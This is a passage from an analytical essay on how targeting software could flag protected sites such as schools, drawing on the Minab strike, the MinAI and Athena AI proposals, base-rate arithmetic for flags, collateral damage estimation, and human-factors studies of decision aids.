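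*Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity* (2024) addresses the harder task of finding schools, in several African countries. The researchers divided each country into overlapping 300-metre squares and dropped those with no settlement. They ran an image classifier on the rest, about 500,000 images for Senegal and 1.2 million for Ghana. They then used the pixels that had most influenced the classifier to estimate where in a square the school stood.

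To choose a threshold, they used the F2 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

A model with 90% recall and 50% precision scores 0.78, while one with 50% recall and 90% precision scores 0.55. The researchers preferred recall because people can more easily remove places wrongly labelled as schools than add schools that the model missed. The same reasoning applies to a check for protected objects, as long as somebody has time to remove the errors.

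A vision model trained to identify schools would have difficulty recognising one in a former barracks. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, warn that performance can fall quickly when real scenes differ from the training data. If nearly all the schools in the training images stand in purpose-built compounds, the model may have learned to recognise the compounds instead of the schools.

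### Comparing old and new images

Comparing an old image of the port-town block with a new one might show that its use has changed. The software lines up two images of the same place, ignores differences caused by shadow, season and camera angle, and marks the differences that remain.

Satellite images show part of the change in Minab. An Amnesty International analysis of the images, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), found that the school was inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

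Armed forces already use similar techniques to find targets. The newsletter article on Maven describes vision models that highlight significant changes in the location of military equipment, since a build-up may indicate a new or newly active base. Software designed to detect a growing base may not detect that part of an old one has closed.

Change detection is better suited to casting doubt on a record than to correcting it. A new wall does not prove that a building has become a school, because a navy might also build one around a fuel store. If a site has visibly changed since the date of its record, the system could flag the record as doubtful for an analyst to check. This would be more selective than a rule based on age alone, which would flag every old record, including those that correctly list a building as a barracks.

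Some changes of use are hard to see in satellite images. If the navy had moved pupils into the block without building a wall or painting a playground, images from before and after the move might look the same. There seem to be few published measurements of how often software detects a change of use, so it is hard to say how many outdated records this method would find.

### Weapons that hold fire

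Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed building a check into the weapon that could abort an attack. People would still choose the target. As the weapon approached, it would search for protected symbols, signs of surrender and people who are out of the fight. It could also store the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites. If it detected a protected object that the targeting staff had not expected, it would abort and log the event for review.

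Galliott and Scholz call this minimally-just AI, or MinAI, and contrast it with more ambitious designs such as roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". Arkin's software would reason about everything the law of war and the rules of engagement permit, including whether civilian harm is proportionate. They think reasoning on this scale is prone to difficulty and could introduce fatal errors of its own. MinAI has a short list of things to avoid, and it can stop an attack that a person has ordered but cannot start one.

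Because the weapon can only call off an attack, its mistakes do limited damage. If it misses a red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have done anyway, and if it detects a cross that isn't there, a lawful attack fails. That is a good argument for the idea, but it assumes that people will check targets as carefully as before, and they may not if they expect the weapon to catch their errors. A failed attack can also lead to deaths, for example if the target was a launcher about to fire at a city.

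A possible objection to MinAI is that fighters would paint red crosses on their own buildings. Galliott and Scholz reply that the law already forbids this and that an army could check suspicious crosses with the Red Cross. They also limit MinAI to unexpected objects so that staff who already know that a hospital is fake can still order an attack on it.

Galliott and Scholz also consider patterns that fool software but not people. One research team altered stop signs so that a classifier read every one as a speed-limit sign. Another team tried the same scenario with a detector, which first has to find the sign in the whole scene, and the detector made no errors. Galliott and Scholz side with the second team but call for more research. In 2026, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues still listed stickers on stop signs among the weaknesses of such models.

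A MinAI weapon's copy of the staff's no-strike list would have the same gap as the original, so the weapon would help the port-town school only if it could recognise a school or the children in the yard.

### Athena AI

The Australian firm Athena AI built a related tool that leaves the decision to a person. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes the software, which identifies protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender or injury, and warns an operator that a person or object cannot be targeted. Operators can see the software's confidence in its labels. The project drew on Galliott and Scholz's proposal from the start. Lawyers, philosophers and human-factors experts helped produce a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months.

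Stephen Bornstein, of the firm behind Athena AI, said in an interview that the system cross-checks one neural network's output against another's (Bradley, 2021, *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets*). This should catch some errors, but if both networks learned from the same images, they may make the same mistakes.

Bornstein also mentioned an AC-130 gunship's attack on a hospital as one of the cases that motivated the project. If he meant the Kunduz attack, a detector for red crosses would not have helped.

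There is little public evidence of how accurate Athena is. Bornstein and Scholz both helped write the 2022 account, which gives no accuracy figures. Athena AI's product sheet, *Athena Artificial Intelligence* (2023), advertises improved compliance with the law. It names two independent reviewers, a human-factors group in Australia's defence science organisation and a Deakin University institute, but leaves out their findings. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed military cadets labels that imitated Athena's. They wrote the labels themselves and made some deliberately wrong, so their experiment measures the cadets' decisions, not the software's accuracy.

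### How often a flag is right

Two figures describe how well a check performs. Sensitivity is the share of real conflicts with protected objects that the system flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of targets without such a conflict that it flags anyway. To judge how far to trust a particular flag, a decision-maker also needs to know how common such conflicts are.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 proposed targets have a protected object in range. The system flags 18 of those 20 (90%) and 49 of the other 980 (5%). Only 18 of its 67 flags (27%) are correct, and two of the 933 unflagged targets (0.2%) have a protected object in range.

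So most flags are wrong even though the system catches nine out of ten conflicts. Conflicts are rare, so wrongly flagging a small share of the 980 targets without one produces more flags than correctly flagging most of the 20 targets with one.

Staff can change these results by moving the threshold for a flag. At a lower threshold, the system flags on weaker evidence, such as a less confident image detection or a more distant object. The middle column of this table is the example above, and the other two are also invented.

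| | Higher threshold | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Flags | 24 | 67 | 215 |
| Correct flags | 14 (58%) | 18 (27%) | 19 (9%) |
| Unflagged targets | 976 | 933 | 785 |
| Unflagged targets with a protected object in range | 6 (0.6%) | 2 (0.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |

Switching from the original threshold to the lower one finds one more protected object but adds 147 false alarms. That may be justified if the object is a school and the staff have time to look into all 215 flags. If they don't have time, they may start dismissing flags unread, and the lower threshold will then bring no benefit.

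Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the system checks targets. At the original threshold, the system is right about 949 of the 1,000 targets, or about 95%. A system that never raised a flag would be right about 980, but it would miss every protected site.

The figures also change with the place, even if the software stays the same. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 targets are near protected objects, as might happen in a dense city. With the original sensitivity and false-alarm rate, 82% of flags would be right, but 20 of the 780 unflagged targets would have a protected object in range. That is 2.6%, compared with 0.2% in the desert, so a blank result would be much less reassuring in the city.

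The review workload also grows with the number of targets. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a war with China could involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. In the original example, 10,000 targets would produce 670 flags. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 112 hours, and the system would still miss 20 real conflicts. Deptula argues that such tools would not apply in that kind of war, because high-value targets such as command bunkers would be far from civilians. Many bunkers probably are, but naval bases are often in towns. An unnamed Defense Department official told the magazine that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk.

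### Why the misses cluster

The risk carried by unflagged targets is concentrated in certain kinds of site, so a single figure like 0.2% does not apply equally to every target.

Suppose that 16 of the 20 protected sites in the example are long established, and the system flags all of them. The other four opened in the past eight years, and it flags two. Its overall sensitivity is still 90% (18 of 20), but its sensitivity for new sites is only 50%. In a fast-growing town where all 20 sites were new, the same system would probably miss about ten.

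Adding datasets makes up for missing sites only if the datasets have different origins. If three datasets each miss 10% of schools and their gaps are independent, only 0.1% of schools will be missing from all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If two of them are copies of the third, 10% will be missing from all three, the same as with one dataset. The operator may see "three sources searched" in both cases. The databases in the Belgrade case failed because they were not independent.

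Palantir's software allows several checks before an attack. A repeated check can catch a clinic added to the list since the previous one, but every check will miss a school that isn't in the data. Four blank results in the target's file may then look like four separate pieces of evidence that no protected site is there.

The strike on a school in Minab may be a real example of how missing data can defeat a check. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary US Central Command assessment that found American intelligence maps did not show the building's conversion to a school. It is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike, but any check that relied only on those maps would have missed the school, however good the software was.

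Other sources did show the school. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's observation that journalists identified the building as civilian from open sources alone. The journalists had the advantage of already knowing which building to look at. A radius search works without that knowledge, though, and could have covered any of those sources that included coordinates.

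A test can also hide the problem if testers take their sample of protected objects from the no-strike list, because a check against the same list will find nearly all of them and the measured sensitivity will be close to 100%. A fair test needs sites from another source, such as an education ministry's current register or visits on the ground. Testers should also report separate results for old and new sites, for each region and for each type of object.

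## What the decision-maker should be shown

A report on protected sites should contain the information a commander needs to decide whether a proposed target is protected, whether attacking it would harm a protected site nearby, and whether the information is good enough to answer either question. After the commander approves an attack, somebody has to notice if the answers change.

An American no-strike list may contain less than that. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, each entry needs a country code, an identification number, the record's status, a function code, a name, coordinates and the method used to derive them. Staff can display the list as a layer on a map. A commander might then see a named point in the port town without learning how far the site extends, when anyone last checked it, or how many people are inside at half past ten. The database behind the list can hold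 more information, but someone has to add it to the display.

### The fields and the reason for each

The report should start with what the object is and why it is protected, because the rules depend on both. For example, an attacker who believes that a hospital has lost its protection must still give a warning, and a label that says only "no-strike" omits that requirement.

The report should next give the site's outline and the distance from the aim point to its nearest edge, with the likely error in the positions of both the site and the aim point. An attack aimed inside the outline would hit the protected object itself, while for one aimed 140 metres away, the decision-maker has to judge how much harm it would do to the surroundings.

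The report should also name who recorded the site and when. An entry from an education ministry and an analyst's guess from a photograph deserve different weight. Databases that copied the same entry should count as one source.

The date of the latest image needs its own line, separate from the date of the record, because a recent image can accompany a very old record. Under the American instruction, an analyst who has no image less than 90 days old must tell the commander about the added risk.

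The decision-maker should be shown conflicting records. If one database lists a site as a barracks and another lists it as a school, software that shows only the official entry removes the doubt that would trigger the legal presumption that the site is civilian.

The decision-maker should be shown how many people are likely to be at the site at the planned hour of impact. Occupancy affects how many people the attack would harm, and the commander may be able to reduce that number easily by attacking at another time. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the strike on the school in Minab killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. The decision-maker should also be told whether the estimate comes from observation of the site or from a timetable, because in wartime a school may be closed by day,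 or families may be sheltering in it at night.

A list of what the software did not search shows the commander where a protected site could still be missing. The last field gives the next action required, the person responsible for it and the deadline. Without a named person, everyone who sees a doubtful record can assume that someone else is dealing with it.

### A sample record

The report for the invented school in the port town might look like this if the software had access to the education ministry's register.

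| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed target | Two-storey block in the north-east corner of the naval base, nominated as a barracks |
| Planned impact | Tuesday 12 May 2026, 10:30 local time |
| Result | Match found: the target appears to be a school |
| Object and protection | Primary school; civilian object. In case of doubt, presume no military use |
| Outline and distance | Building and yard, 60 by 45 metres, accurate to about 10 metres. The aim point is inside the outline |
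| Source | Education ministry register, entry of September 2018, imported in March 2026. No analyst has verified it |
| Latest image | 2 May 2026. Shows a wall between the block and the base, and small goalposts in the yard |
| Conflicting record | Military database: part of the naval base. Last edited in February 2018 |
| Likely occupancy | About 180 pupils and 12 staff at 10:30 on a school day, according to the register. Nobody has observed the site. Use at night unknown |
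| Not searched | Aid organisations' notifications (connection down since 9 May); local news |
| Next step | Hold approval. Imagery analyst to resolve the conflict by 18:00 on 11 May; legal adviser to review the result |
| Search run | 11 May 2026, 09:00. Repeat before launch |

The newer record and the photograph both indicate a school, and the only evidence for a barracks is eight years old. The commander can see this problem without understanding the matching software.

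### Three results that a blank screen merges

The sample shows a match. A display that shows only matches would be blank after a sound search that found nothing, and also after a poor one. The block's record could instead read as follows:

| Result | Wording on the screen |
|---|---|
| Match found | The target appears to be a school. Hold approval until an analyst has resolved the conflicting records. |
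| Current search found none | No protected object found within 300 metres. The no-strike list, the education and health registers and aid notifications were all updated in the past 30 days. The image of 2 May is consistent with a barracks. In the last test, these sources contained 19 of 20 schools in this province. |
| No adequate search | No conclusion. The only source searched was the military database, whose record dates from February 2018. The image of 2 May shows a wall that is not in that record. Check the education register and have an analyst examine the block before approval. |

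The third result would have served the port town best, because the software can produce it without anyone knowing about the school. It only has to compare dates and flag that one source is too few. The second result is reassuring but includes a reminder that one school in 20 was missing.

Somebody has to define in advance what counts as an adequate search. A reasonable definition might require that certain sources responded, that each was recent enough, that the search radius covered the area of the weapon's effects, and that someone had compared a new image with the old record. If the definition is too strict, nearly every target will be marked "no adequate search" and staff will stop reading that result.

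Wolf reads Article 57 to mean that a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military burden, such as delay or extra staff. Wolf compares a system that misclassifies two in ten proposed targets with one that misclassifies one in 100. Halving the error rate would prevent 100 errors per 1,000 targets with the first system and five with the second, so the same extra check may be required for the first but not the second. By the same reasoning, an army could require more searching before striking a building that has changed hands, or one in a town with poor registers, than before striking a bunker in the desert.

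### What is needed at each stage

When a target is nominated, there is usually still time to gather more information. The analyst needs to see conflicting information, old dates and unsearched sources at this stage, because a request for a new image may take days. Occupancy at a particular hour can be shown later. American practice already requires some of this information early. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* quotes a rule that a target's electronic folder must include at least minimal collateral damage considerations before intelligence agencies vet it.

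When approving an attack, the commander needs to see the full record, from a search recent enough to include new entries. The Joint Chiefs' instruction requires a check against the latest no-strike list beforehand and calls collateral damage estimates "perishable". The approval could therefore include an expiry time and a list of events that would cancel it, such as a new record inside the search radius.

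Some militaries use the term "pattern of life" for the movements and routines of people around a target. Software can't make those routines happen any faster, so an observer still has to wait for them. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023) gives the example of the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The responsible commander said there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Stewart and Hinds add that older video would not have helped, since the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people in the city behaved.

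Between approval and impact, people need to see only what has changed. A message to the crew could be as short as "possible school at aim point, new record, recall possible until 10:26". It should reach whoever can still stop the attack without having to pass through everyone who approved it. In Kunduz, the order to stop took 13 minutes to reach the gunship.

The crew should not need proof to pause an attack. It should be enough that a protected site has been newly recorded near the target, children or ambulances appear on camera, the coordinates have been corrected, or a building does not match its description. A mistaken pause does little harm if the target is a barracks, which will normally still be there tomorrow. A mobile missile launcher may have moved or fired within ten minutes, so a commander can reasonably ask for stronger evidence before calling off the attack.

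### When the communications link fails

Some weapons cannot be recalled once the aircraft releases them. Others have a data link that lets a crew redirect them or abort the strike until shortly before impact. If that link fails, headquarters may learn about the school but be unable to act.

More of the decision then has to be made before launch. The commander needs to know how late the weapon can be recalled, what it will do if it loses contact, and what to expect at the target throughout the flight. A missile that flies 600 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour takes 45 minutes. If it leaves at 06:40, when the school is empty, it arrives at 07:25, when the first pupils may be in the yard.

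Whether a weapon should abort when it loses contact is a hard choice. One reason to abort is that the approval may have depended on someone watching the site. Under the Joint Chiefs' instruction, a refined casualty estimate is valid only while staff maintain the identification of the target and the pattern-of-life data. But if weapons aborted whenever they lost contact, an enemy could protect every target by jamming the link, and an aborted missile could still do harm where it lands.

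One solution is to set the rule for a lost link separately for each target. If the commander approved the attack because a drone showed an empty yard, the weapon should abort if nobody can watch the yard any more. If the target is an isolated bunker and a current search found nothing near it, the link could have added little, so the weapon can continue. An onboard detector of the kind Galliott and Scholz propose could still call off the attack without a link.

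A crew can also lose contact with its headquarters, as the crew over Kunduz partly did. This calls for a simpler precaution, which is to load the list of nearby protected sites before take-off and have someone read it out over the radio if the file has not arrived.

### How the record feeds collateral damage estimation

Collateral damage estimation uses the outlines, distances and occupancy in these records to work out whether a particular weapon is likely to harm civilians. The American version consists of five questions. Has someone identified the target? Are there protected objects or civilians within the weapon's effects? Can a different weapon or method reduce the harm? If not, how many casualties are likely? Would those casualties be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

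Staff answer them through up to five levels of analysis:

1. They draw an area around the target with a radius large enough for almost any non-nuclear American weapon, and identify every civilian or protected object inside it. If images are available, they also look for objects that are missing from the no-strike list.
2. They repeat the comparison with a radius for precision-guided weapons in general.
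3. They use the radius for a specific weapon and fuze.
4. They consider how nearby buildings are constructed, and normally require the bomb to explode inside the target or underground, which absorbs fragments.
5. They estimate casualties.

If no object lies within the radius at any of the first four levels, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally stops. But some targets, such as those with both military and civilian uses, always need a casualty estimate.

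Suppose the target is a fuel store on the base and the school building is 140 metres away. With invented radii of 600, 300, 160 and 60 metres for the first four levels, the building is inside the radius at levels 1 to 3 and outside it at level 4, so the staff go to level 4 and choose a bomb that explodes underground. If a faulty record puts the building 180 metres away, they stop at level 3 and may choose a bomb that throws fragments as far as the school.

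The site's recorded outline also affects the casualty estimate. If the record includes the school yard as an outdoor area, and the yard is inside the level 3 radius, the staff must estimate casualties among people outside, which they might not do if the record includes only the building.

The radii allow for the weapon's delivery error and the error in the target's location. These are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of six and eight metres give a total of ten. Neither error includes a mistake in the recorded position of the school.

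The staff estimate casualties by multiplying floor area by a standard population density for the building type and time of day, then applying a factor for the weapon's effects. If the school has two floors of 30 by 12 metres, its floor area is about 7,750 square feet. At an invented density of 25 people per 1,000 square feet, about 194 people would be inside by day. A table that assumes the school is empty at night would give zero, even if families were sleeping in the classrooms.

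### What the estimate does not ask

The procedure starts after somebody else has identified the target. The analyst has to confirm that this was done but is not responsible for doing it. According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, a cause that the calculation largely leaves out.

This could get the pupils in the port-town block killed. If the staff accept the block as a barracks, they measure the distance from it to its neighbours and do not count the pupils inside as civilians. The first level of analysis gives staff two chances to notice the error, because they must work out the function of each part of the target and whether it also serves a civilian purpose. But if they take the answers from the old database record, they will repeat the mistake.

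The method also leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, which could matter a great deal at a fuel store. It is not required for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, the largest calibre on gunships like the one that attacked the hospital in Kunduz. (The edition with this rule came out two months after that attack.)

The number also does not settle whether the harm would be excessive. A commander has to judge that, because the lives of pupils and the value of a fuel store have no common unit. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that relying too much on computed estimates could displace this judgement and make civilian harm seem normal.

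It is also unclear how accurate the estimates are. The Department of Defense has argued that collecting statistics on their accuracy is impractical. The analyst Larry Lewis told Defense Daily that it is both practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm differ. Lewis seems right, at least for strikes that someone later investigates. Without these statistics, a commander who reads "three expected casualties" cannot know whether such estimates tend to be low.

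### Should the system recommend?

Few people object to software that shows where the schools are. The dispute begins when it also proposes what to do.

The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* urges caution about tools that recommend actions or make predictions. It contrasts software that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with software that predicts, with 85% confidence, that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and advises an artillery strike. The second output combines several judgements that people used to make separately, and the user can only accept or reject them together. An output like "occupied barracks, strike at 10:30" would likewise give the commander no obvious point at which to ask about a school. The paper adds that relying on a single output to decide whether an object is a military objective probably does not meet the duty to assess all available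 information.

Defenders of such systems reply that a recommendation is only one input. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE argues that Israel confines its AI systems to the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that experts, including legal advisers, later check the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. Their review adds much more if they have their own evidence than if they see only the file that the system helped to produce. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* warns that using such systems to speed up targeting encourages reliance on unverified output.

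A rule that software may inform but not recommend would not remove the problem, because information also influences people. A map that shows the military record but leaves out the ministry's entry contains no recommendation, yet it makes one decision much more likely. Dorsey and Bo reject the view that such software merely assists, and they urge regulators, militaries and technologists to look beyond autonomous weapons.

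Wolf describes two ways a human reviewer can contribute. The reviewer can look at the data the system used and ask whether the proposal seems right, which Wolf calls a plausibility test, or can check a feature the system has not used. For the block, the second option might mean checking the goalposts in a photograph that the software never processed. This option seems more promising because it can reveal an error that is present in all of the system's data. Wolf also argues that many precautions belong outside the review, for example in choosing the features the system uses to classify targets, so the reviewer should not have to catch everything.

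The sample record does include a recommendation to pause and look again. This is easier to defend than a recommendation to attack, because a mistaken pause usually causes delay rather than deaths. But the system should not recommend skipping a check, since "no further review needed" would have much the same effect as a blank screen.

### An advisory flag or a block

A flag leaves the commander free to proceed. A block stops the process until someone with more authority lifts it.

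American rules contain both. The regional commander or a designated representative normally has to take an object off the no-strike list before it can be attacked. Exceptions apply when intelligence confirms military use and the strike is urgent, and when troops are taking fire from the site. A protected site that is only near the target does not block an attack in this way. The decision goes to a higher level of command if the estimated casualties exceed a limit in the rules of engagement, though Defense Daily refers to that limit as a former measure. The Joint Chiefs' instruction also rejects using the estimate as the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target. Similarly, CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine centre, presents collateral damage estimation as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework".

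The argument for a block is that a tired or hurried commander cannot click past it, and a second person has to look at the evidence. One argument against it is the number of false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, the system raised 67 flags and 49 of them were wrong. A senior officer who spent half an hour on each flag would need more than 33 hours, and might soon start lifting blocks in batches. The officer may also know less about the site than the person who asked for the block to be lifted. When soldiers are under attack, the delay can also lead to deaths.

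It makes sense to block strikes where an error would be worst and flag the rest. An aim point inside a protected site's outline should require approval from a higher authority. A clinic at the edge of the search radius could produce a flag and a collateral damage estimate.

A block that responds only to matches would not protect a school that is missing from all the data. "No adequate search" should therefore also stop a planned attack until a better search has been done. Approval from a more senior officer should not be enough, because an officer who has seen no new photograph knows no more about the area than the analyst does. Self-defence would need an exception, as it does under the present rules.

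### The full record or a summary

The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output, compare it with another source, and have time to think. This favours showing the full record, but Wolf doubts that a person could retrace all the steps of a complex classification in the time operations allow, which is a reason to show less.

The main argument for a summary is that operators have little time. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* cites media reports that Maven helped American forces sustain a high pace of operations against Iran. At that pace, nobody will read 12 lines about every target. But the pace is partly a choice. Human Rights Watch argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take precautions. Stewart and Hinds add that slowing down lets people see more, understand more and develop alternatives,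 including not attacking.

The analyst and the legal adviser should always have the full record, because their job is to test it. The commander could start with a few lines and open the rest when something looks wrong. For the block, these might read: "Appears to be a school. Military record from 2018 disagrees. About 190 people inside at 10:30. Hold for analyst." If the summary gave the target's name but left out the disagreement, the commander would again see the target described only as "barracks".

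## How the form of a warning changes the decision

A screen that describes the port-town block can lead to a different decision from one that recommends attacking it, even when both draw on the same records. Psychologists have measured such effects with pilots, soldiers, students and online volunteers, mostly using simulated aids whose errors they had scheduled in advance. The results are therefore good evidence of how people react to a wrong answer, but they don't show how often real software gives one. Some newer studies use language models, mainly to test the effects of explanations, expressions of doubt and the order in which people and software give their answers.

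### Describing the situation or recommending an action

A status display describes the situation and leaves the user to work out what to do. A command display recommends an action, which removes that step and, with it, a chance to notice that something doesn't fit.

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, asked participants in a simulated air-defence task to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. An aid gave participants the aircraft's status, a recommendation or both. All three versions helped about equally when the aid was right. When it was wrong, performance fell less among participants who had seen only the status than among those who had seen a recommendation.

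Aircraft icing is a harsher test because ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane call for nearly opposite responses. If ice makes the wings stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If it makes the tailplane stall, the usual recovery is to raise the nose and retract the flaps. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches, 16 of them with ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The displays were right 70% of the time.

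Accurate information helped pilots with either a status or a command display. Pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. In one comparison, the stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

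In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied a task closer to military targeting. Eighteen participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. One version of the aid only organised the relevant information, and three others recommended choices in different ways. With the 80% aid, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. With the 60% aid, both kinds of error reduced accuracy, so giving operators only information does not protect their decisions if that information is wrong often enough.

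A wrong answer from a decision aid can also slow people down. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, a study mainly about genetic differences between decision-makers, also used an aid that was right 80% of the time. Participants were slower and less accurate when the aid was wrong. Some may have sensed a conflict without resolving it.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found the same pattern beyond these few tasks. More automation generally improved routine performance but made performance worse when the automation failed. This harm increased most clearly when an aid went from analysing information to selecting an action.

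None of these experiments involved protected sites, but it is reasonable to infer that the screen should describe what the records contain and omit "strike" or "clear to proceed". A description's advantage probably depends on the reader having something to compare it with. A pilot with a wrong status display could still feel the aircraft shaking, but a commander who reads the description "barracks" has no such cue unless the photograph is on the same screen. A command could still be better where a slow response is worse than a wrong one. For protected sites, the obvious candidate is a late message telling a crew to hold fire.

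### Stating how reliable the aid is

Users who have no figure for an aid's reliability have to estimate it from experience, and they tend to do this badly. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate an imperfect aid, perhaps because they expected it to be flawless and give each error too much weight. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that an aid can be worse than none if it is right less than about 70–75% of the time.

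Canadian defence researchers studied this problem with a combat identification aid, a device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the device shows "unknown", and the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder. "Unknown" therefore means much the same as an empty result in a check for protected sites, and people can misread it in the same way.

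Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, told some participants how reliable the aid was and left others to work it out. To measure whether people relied on it too much, they used signal detection theory, which distinguishes between sensitivity, or how well a person tells enemies from friends, and response bias, or how much evidence the person wants before shooting. Sensitivity in this sense differs from the sensitivity of a check, which is the share of real conflicts it flags.

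The best response bias can be calculated. Suppose that half the people a soldier meets are enemies and the device gets no reply from a quarter of friends. Out of 100 people, it will then show "unknown" for 50 enemies and 12.5 friends, so 80% of "unknown" results are enemies. If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad, the soldier should shoot when

(probability of the visible evidence if enemy) / (probability of the visible evidence if friend) > 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

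If the device fails to identify half of all friends, only 67% of "unknown" results are enemies, and the threshold rises to 0.5. A soldier who keeps the same threshold in both cases is ignoring the device's reliability. In practice, shooting a friend is usually much worse than waiting, which raises both thresholds.

Summarising the results in *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) reported that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, and that their reliance on it only loosely matched how reliable they believed it to be. These beliefs affected how far they trusted the aid, and their trust affected how they used it. When the researchers told them the true reliability, both trust and reliance became more appropriate.

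In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested ways to display an identification aid's reliability. They compared a pie chart with a mesh that broke up as reliability fell, and showed each either as part of the identity symbol or separately. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both identity and reliability, and they told enemies from friends better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, which used still images, the mesh helped only at the lower levels of reliability.

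These experiments used a modified computer game, which Bryant acknowledged lacked realism. The project dropped a planned field evaluation because the team could not find an exercise that allowed enough experimental control. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a more realistic but very small test. Twelve military police soldiers fired live rounds while wearing goggles that dimmed their vision, with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects.

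A study of sonar shows that a disclosed figure can raise trust without improving decisions. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 adults from a Canadian university community to find mines in images of the sea floor. Half the images contained a mine, which the researchers had inserted. In some blocks of trials, an aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83% of trials at both of its settings but made different errors:

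| | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 50 images without a mine | 6 (12%) | 12 (24%) |
| Misses in 50 images with a mine | 11 (22%) | 5 (10%) |
| Rectangles that were correct | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |
| Images without a rectangle that contained a mine | 11 of 55 (20%) | 5 of 43 (12%) |

The researchers told one group about the aid's setting and its false-alarm rate. This group trusted the aid more, and its members were about equally ready to report a mine at either setting. The uninformed group was readier to report one when the aid gave more false alarms. But the informed group was no better at distinguishing mines from other objects. Participants were 81% and 82% accurate with the aid, compared with 84% in their second block of trials without it, so it is doubtful that trusting the aid more was a benefit.

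The wording may also have misled the informed group. The script described false alarms on 24% or 12% "of the trials", but these were percentages of the images without a mine, so false alarms occurred on half as many trials as stated. Participants also needed two other figures, how often a rectangle is right and how often an image without a rectangle contains a mine. These are in the last two rows of the table and have to be worked out from the first two.

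A related question is whether language models should express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the search engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

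The combat identification results suggest that a check for protected sites should show its reliability beside each result, since a figure in a manual or a corner of the screen is like the separated display. For the block, the check should show its reliability for recently opened schools, not the system's overall accuracy. The results also suggest fading or breaking up the outline of a poorly supported record, but this would need testing to see whether commanders read it as a doubtful school or an unimportant one.

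### The balance of false alarms and misses

Each false alarm makes users less willing to act on the next flag, while each miss they discover makes them less willing to carry on without checking when there is no flag. Researchers call acting on a flag "compliance" and carrying on without one "reliance", a narrower sense of the word than in "calibrated reliance". Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, built a model on this distinction and tested it in two experiments in which participants searched for targets while monitoring the systems of a simulated unmanned aircraft.

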